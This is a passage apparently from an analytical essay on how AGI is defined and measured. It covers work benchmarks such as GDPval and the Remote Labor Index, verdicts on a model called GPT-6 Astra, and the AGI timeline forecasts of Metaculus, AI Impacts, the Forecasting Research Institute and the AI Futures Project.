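Gary Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He judged Astra against ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and said it could do only one or two of them. The two men had agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

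Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* replies that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. The objection is fair, because the list includes writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Hardly any well-educated adult could do eight of the ten. A system could therefore fail the test and still have human-level intelligence, though passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as Marcus and Brundage said.

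### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI directly with professionals in 44 occupations across nine large industries. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write its 1,320 tasks, which require documents, slides, spreadsheets and similar work. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives the example of answering a dissatisfied customer by email. According to CoinGeek, when the benchmark launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 produced work at least as good as the expert's on 47 per cent of 220 tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 38.8 per cent.

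More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of GDPval. Claude Opus 4.8 led in early June 2026 with a score of 1890. The score compares models with one another, as chess ratings compare players, so it doesn't show how many experts the model would match.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, video animations and data analysis. Its 240 projects span 23 fields. They took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* and The Decoder, an average of more than 25 hours and about $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

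| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, which Clark (2026) considers a significant improvement in *Import AI 464*. Some of the gain comes from better software around the models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

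If each project has one professional's work for comparison, the automation rate estimates the system's average percentile among such professionals. A system at or above their median on at least half of the projects would score at least 25 per cent (half of one half), even if it lost every comparison on the rest. Fable 5 scored 16.1 per cent, and a system with a true rate of 25 per cent would score that low on 240 projects only about once in a thousand times. So Fable 5 was below human-level on this kind of work in July 2026, even if "most" means only half.

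This conclusion has limits. The comparison work probably comes from freelancers who did the job properly, so it may be better than the median work of everyone who might have taken the job. The projects also include a lot of design and video, which may not suit a language model. Finally, the conclusion is based on Fable 5, not Astra, which came out two months later.

The same calculation can't settle the question for GDPval. An average of 47 per cent could mean that Claude Opus 4.1 was at the 47th percentile on every task, and so below the median on all of them, or that it was at the 50th percentile on 94 per cent of tasks and at the 0th percentile on the rest.

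The best systems of autumn 2025 scored 47 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, so the results depended heavily on which paid work was tested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, which also involves finding out what needs doing. Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work supports this caution, since no model met the standard for employees.

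### Verdicts on Astra

The table applies each definition to GPT-6 Astra. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that lacks an adequate human baseline for the tasks in the definition.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Probably meets | GPT-4.5 already did well against real people |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Meets † | It does many new tasks from a description |
| Chen and colleagues | Meets † | They already counted weaker models |
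| Legg and Goertzel | Undecided † | Test results cover few of the things people typically do |
| Shanahan | Undecided † | Human comparisons of learning cover only small games |
| High-level machine intelligence | Fails | "Every task" includes physical ones |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided † | Its scores on office tasks lack professionals' scores |
| Marcus's five tasks | Fails | It can't cook in a kitchen |
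| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Fails, on Marcus's count † | He credits it with one or two |
| Suleyman's test | Undecided † | The test has no human success rate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Undecided † | Some abilities lack a direct test of Astra |
| ARC Prize | Undecided † | The definition covers any skill, and the test covers games |
| Huang's billion-dollar company | Undecided † | Still hypothetical, as an analyst told Fortune |

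Astra meets the definitions that require the least depth. It clearly fails two, both because they include physical work, which many people would leave out of a definition of intelligence. Most of the rest are undecided because there is no comparison with people, and a better model wouldn't change that.

On the staged scale, the evidence has to be broken down by kind of task.

| Kind of task | Stage the evidence supports | Evidence |
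|---|---|---|
| Learning small, unfamiliar games | Human-level or higher | Fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels |
| Conversation in text | Human-level | GPT-4.5's result in the imitation game |
| Research mathematics | Probably expert or higher † | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems |
| Operating a computer | Undecided † | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 |
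| Admitting ignorance | Undecided † | Hallucination rate of 51% |
| Learning over weeks | Undecided † | ARC-AGI-3 tests single sessions |
| Freelance projects | Below human-level | Fable 5's rate of 16.1% |

If these seven kinds of task counted equally, Astra would need to reach human-level on only one more to have done so on "most" of them. If the required share were 90 per cent, the freelance projects alone would keep Astra below human-level, assuming it does no better at them than Fable 5. The safest overall rating is therefore at least Emerging. Human-level is plausible, especially for short computer tasks, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

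### Which disagreements would survive a shared scale

Asking both sides to predict a test result can help separate disputes about facts from disputes about words. Suppose Chen and Marcus agreed on 100 tasks, a group of skilled adults, a success rate and a required share. Different predicted scores would show that they disagreed about what the system can do. If they predicted the same score and still argued about whether the system was AGI, their dispute would be about the definition.

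Much of the argument would end if both sides named a level on the staged scale instead of saying "AGI". Story's objection about bodies would no longer apply, because the Levels of AGI paper doesn't require physical tasks. Conner's objection about autonomy would apply to the separate autonomy scale instead.

Even with a shared scale, people would still disagree about factual questions, such as whether benchmark scores carry over to messy work, how much of models' performance comes from practice on similar questions, and whether models can keep learning for months. But they would know which measurements could change their minds.

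Maudlin, Vannacci and Salvaggio could accept a system's rating and still deny that it thinks. They disagree with Chen and colleagues about what intelligence is, and measuring a system's percentile cannot settle that question. This disagreement matters much less than the rating to someone deciding on safeguards or planning for job losses.

Other critics might reject the scale entirely. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short response to the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" that AI has in one sense and lacks in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) similarly rejects the idea of intelligence as one line along which systems advance, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single field. Critics who hold this view could accept all seven rows of the table above and object only to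 adding them up. The dispute would then be about which tasks to include and how many a system must pass.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) takes the most extreme position, that AGI is impossible. The essay cites recent benchmark audits as a reason to distrust apparent progress. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults, but faults in a test don't show that an ability is impossible, and the audit doesn't affect results on sound tests with private tasks. On a staged scale, the essay's claim would have to become a prediction that no machine will ever reach a particular stage. Evaluators could disprove that prediction by finding a machine that reached the stage, but no finite number of failures could prove it.

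## Forecasting one threshold and forecasting several

People disagree about whether AI has reached AGI, and about when it will, partly because they define AGI differently. In a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Forecasts based on more exact definitions range from 2027 to 2098.

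### Four definitions and their dates

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question on each of two versions of AGI. The easier version, which Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put to forecasters, is a "weakly general" AI system. In the early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system had to:

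- pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play

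These were supposed to be things that a typical college-educated person could easily do, although only a quarter of students reach that SAT score.

The harder version is the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives these criteria:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
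- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions
- average at least 90 per cent on a large set of questions from many subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its best single answer

The February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the 90 per cent average, so a system could now pass even if it were very weak in one subject.

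The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher threshold. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and it is compared with human performance in 2025. This is an expert threshold, but a footnote in the same post describes the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a considerably higher level.

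AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Threshold | When people made the forecast | Median date | Condition |
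|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | By 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | None |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | By 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | 2050 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | 2047 | The same |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |

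The institute's forecasts assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which makes AGI look closer than the panel thinks it is. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that the panel will agree by then. If it does, the expert puts the chance of agreement at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of about 40 per cent by 2050, rising to 50 per cent in about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

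The effect of definitions is clearest in the two Metaculus questions, where forecasts on the same website are three years apart. When comparing different organisations' forecasts, the choice of forecasters and the method can matter more than the definition. High-level machine intelligence is stricter than the institute's AGI in most respects, since it covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date for it than the institute's experts gave for AGI.

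The name of a threshold can mislead because the same name can have different definitions. Besides the "every task" definition of high-level machine intelligence, Sarma and colleagues give one that only requires a system to do the work of most professions as well as a typical human. A system could meet this easier definition decades before the stricter one.

### Who decides that the date has come

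A Metaculus question resolves when somebody shows that a system meets the criteria or its developers make a confident, credible statement that it does. In the early wording of the weaker question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on any dispute. In the question about a general AI system, the same kind of committee can also decide the outcome without a demonstration or a statement. The official date is when the system and its abilities became public, which may be well before anyone decides that it qualifies.

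This explains why the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI, which runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, begins a month before the date of the forecast. Forecasters were in effect giving about a one in four chance that a qualifying system had already been announced. But general statements that AGI had arrived, such as Brockman's and Huang's in September, did not settle either question, because neither man addressed the criteria involving Atari games or model cars.

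The rules for the general AI system also treat reliability strangely. The system has to pass the Turing test "reliably", but one well-designed demonstration is enough, and it has to build the model car only once.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids these details by asking panellists to predict whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear answer, but panellists are then forecasting the panel's opinion rather than whether AI will meet the criteria. Someone might think there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will meet the criteria by 2060 but only a 70 per cent chance that most of the panel will say so. According to the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its description of an earlier forecast of this kind after critics pointed out this difference.

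AI Impacts' survey records what researchers believe and has no resolution procedure. This means nobody has to decide when high-level machine intelligence has arrived, but the survey also doesn't score respondents for accuracy.

Sarma and colleagues argue that a forecasting website needs checkable criteria, which make its target narrower and easier to reach than AGI as most people understand it. This probably explains part of the gap between Metaculus and the surveys. The rest may come from differences in who answered and when. AI Impacts published its survey answers 21 months after collecting them, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied.

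### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey, which also included a question about occupations. The combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2042 for machines that can do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2098 for machines that can do all occupations.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
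|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The order of these two dates looks impossible. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The reverse need not hold, because some tasks aren't part of any job. So the date for all tasks should be the same as the date for all occupations, or later.

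Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, but AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes both questions as being about when automation becomes *feasible*, and the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Some respondents may still have predicted when machines would take over the jobs, which could explain the gap, but neither question asked for that.

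The survey paper doesn't fully explain the gap. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, it notes that being able to do all tasks seems to imply being able to do all occupations. It suggests that differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may account for some of the gap. Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect people to build machines that are better at everything and then leave them idle for generations.

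Perhaps the answers differ because the two phrases bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest short, separate pieces of work, such as translating a page or diagnosing a patient from a scan. "Every occupation" may lead people to look for the hardest job to automate, perhaps nursery teacher or judge, and to think about responsibility, relationships and years of experience. If so, many respondents were not taking "every task" literally. The survey also gave the two questions to different respondents, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

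Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing while keeping the same definition can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. That is a large effect, but a 56-year gap would require several shifts of that size.

AI Impacts' reanalysis pools the answers to the two questions and suggests this summary: experts think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20 per cent) to be feasible by 2048 and likely (80 per cent) to be feasible by 2103. This is less misleading than quoting either median alone. But the pooled forecast mixes uncertainty about AI with confusion about the question, and someone planning for 2048 would want to know how much of each there is. Asking the same people both questions, one after the other, would help separate the two.

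### Forecasting the interval

With several thresholds, people can also forecast the time between them, which may matter more than any single date. If a government needs two years to pass a law after human-level AI appears, it needs to know how likely AI is to reach the next threshold within those two years.

Metaculus asks forecasters how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026 the median forecast was 28.1 months. Forecasters gave about a one in four chance that the gap would be shorter than 8.45 months and a similar chance that it would be longer than 117 months, or almost ten years. Earlier copies of Metaculus pages, including *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, show how the forecasts changed.

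| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Weakly general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | 42.2 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 32.8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28.1 months |

The forecast date for weakly general AI hardly moved in 20 months, while the expected time from that point to superintelligence fell by a third. Someone who followed only forecasts for the easier threshold would have missed that change.

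Adding the median interval to the median date does not give the median date for superintelligence, because both forecasts allow for very long delays. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. That order would make no sense if a superintelligence could also meet the criteria for a general AI system. If the date and the interval are independent, a rough calculation from the published ranges puts the median for superintelligence in 2031 or 2032, after the general system. The two groups of forecasters may also have different views, since only 357 people had answered the question about the interval, compared with about 1,900 for the general system.

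Forecasts of the interval between ability and use more directly address the problem that Sarma and colleagues find in the survey. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, an undated post, gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50 per cent chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. Readers can disagree with either estimate without confusing ability with use. As an example of a long delay, Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that factories in the United States took two to four decades to become much more productive after they first adopted electricity, although software can spread much faster than electric motors.

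### A rule for consistent forecasts

If every expert system is also human-level, the chance of reaching expert level by a given year can't be higher than the chance of reaching human-level by then. With $T_H$ and $T_E$ as the dates on which AI first reaches the two levels, for any year *y*

$$P(T_E \le y) \le P(T_H \le y)$$

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Level | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
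|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| Expert | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Exceptional | 20% | 45% | 65% |

These forecasts are consistent, because no probability is higher than the one above it. They also imply a 15 per cent chance that AI will be human-level but not expert at the end of 2030. If AI is human-level by then, the chance that it is also expert is 35/50, or 70 per cent.

Suppose the forecaster had instead given 60 per cent for expert by 2030 and kept 50 per cent for human-level. If she bet at those odds, she would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if AI reaches expert level by 2030, and sell a similar ticket on human-level for 50p. She would lose 10p if AI reached both levels or neither, and £1.10 if it reached only human-level. She would lose money whatever happened, so her two probabilities can't both be right.

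The rule checks the dates but barely constrains the interval between them. For example, human-level AI might be equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, and expert AI in 2040 or 2050. The interval could always be 10 years, or it could be 20 years if human-level AI arrives in 2030 and zero if it arrives in 2040. The forecasts for each level are the same in both cases, so anyone interested in the interval has to ask about it separately.

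The rule applies only if the levels share the same tasks, reference group, required share and conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the human-level question includes learning a job over several months, while the expert question covers only computer tasks that take less than a day. A forecaster could reasonably give 30 per cent for human-level by 2030 and 55 per cent for expert by the same date, because she expects AI to master short computer tasks before it can learn a job over several months.

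Published forecasts have the same problem. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria for AGI and still fail to build the model Ferrari that Metaculus requires of a general AI system, so forecasts can put the institute's AGI earlier without contradiction. The conflict between the task and occupation forecasts in the AI Impacts survey is harder to justify, because the tasks in that survey include the occupations.

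### Milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a ladder based mainly on what AI can do for AI research. Its August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uses three milestones:

1. Automated coder: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. Top-expert-dominating AI: an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
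3. Artificial superintelligence, which lies beyond the best humans.

The project's forecasts of these dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. If a government slowed AI development and delayed a milestone, the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong. The project says it was previously unclear about this condition and that some of its forecasters had made different assumptions.

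Its simplest way to date the automated coder starts with how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, an automated coder requires a factor of *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, the remaining time is

$$D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *D* at five months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. Raising the threshold *U* from 20 to 32, the value in the project's full model, adds less than four months. Changing *u*, the estimate of today's speed-up, has a much larger effect. The wait is about 44 months if *u* is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and about 13 months if it is 4, the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. Measuring current systems better would therefore improve this forecast much more than defining the threshold more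 exactly.

Kokotajlo also compares events with *AI 2027*, the project's earlier scenario. If progress continues at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks the model is overconfident, so he gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035, both lower than the model's output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a newer update from November. According to the update's title, the intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in ability as AI systems improve their successors, looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All".

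An automated coder would speed up the research needed for the next milestone on this ladder, so its arrival should change forecasts of every later milestone. Reaching the 90th percentile at accountancy would have much less effect on how soon AI reached the 99th. The research milestones are therefore better than percentile levels for forecasting how fast AI will improve itself.

These milestones are worse for describing how capable AI is in general. An automated coder could be useless at teaching, and it could even be worse than a good engineer at some coding tasks if its speed and low cost made up for that, so it doesn't correspond to any percentile level. Top-expert-dominating AI is above exceptional on most readings, but it only has to equal the best experts, so it may fall just short of superhuman. The ladder has no separate milestones for human-level and expert general intelligence, although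 both could have large effects on jobs before AI matches the best people.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell when the automated coder had arrived. The definition depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice.

### The price of more thresholds

Forecasters can discover their errors sooner if they forecast an early threshold as well as a distant one. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured in human time, that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Anyone who had expected slow progress had a reason to reconsider within weeks, whereas a forecast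 of AGI in 2050 can't be tested that soon.

Reaching one threshold earlier or later than forecast may be only weak evidence of when the next will be reached. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect similar progress on benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

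More thresholds also mean more rules to write, more verdicts to dispute and, at the higher percentiles, many more skilled people to test. Forecasters become scarce too. For example, in October 2026 Metaculus had only 28 predictions of the share of Americans employed five years after AGI, with a median of 39.7 per cent. The definition of the highest threshold may also be vague. In the first half of 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a median date of 2039 for an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no deliberate slowdown or catastrophe. A reader asked for a more concrete definition because "much better" could mean almost anything.

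The SAT requirement for weakly general AI shows that a precise criterion can age badly. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams in a system's training data, so that the system has to do the mathematics rather than remember the answers. That limit seemed reasonable in 2020, but developers now train models on enormous collections of internet text, which very likely include far more than ten exams. A model could get every question right and still fail the criterion, and outsiders usually can't check how many exams it was trained on because companies don't publish their training data.

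Passing other criteria has meant less than their designers hoped. Blockchain News reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI has met three of the four criteria for weakly general AI: GPT-3 on Winograd schemas, GPT-4 on the SAT and GPT-4.5 on the Turing test. Blockchain News says these claims need checking. Also, three models are not one unified system. If GPT-3 did pass the Winograd test, it still made elementary common-sense mistakes elsewhere.

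That leaves Montezuma's Revenge as the reported obstacle. Metaculus forecasters once expected weakly general AI by 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. One person there bet against it because of this game and the requirement for a unified system. The date passed without a resolution. If a laboratory runs the game and meets the last condition, the official date for weakly general AI may depend on when someone chose to try, and the countdown to superintelligence would start from that date too.
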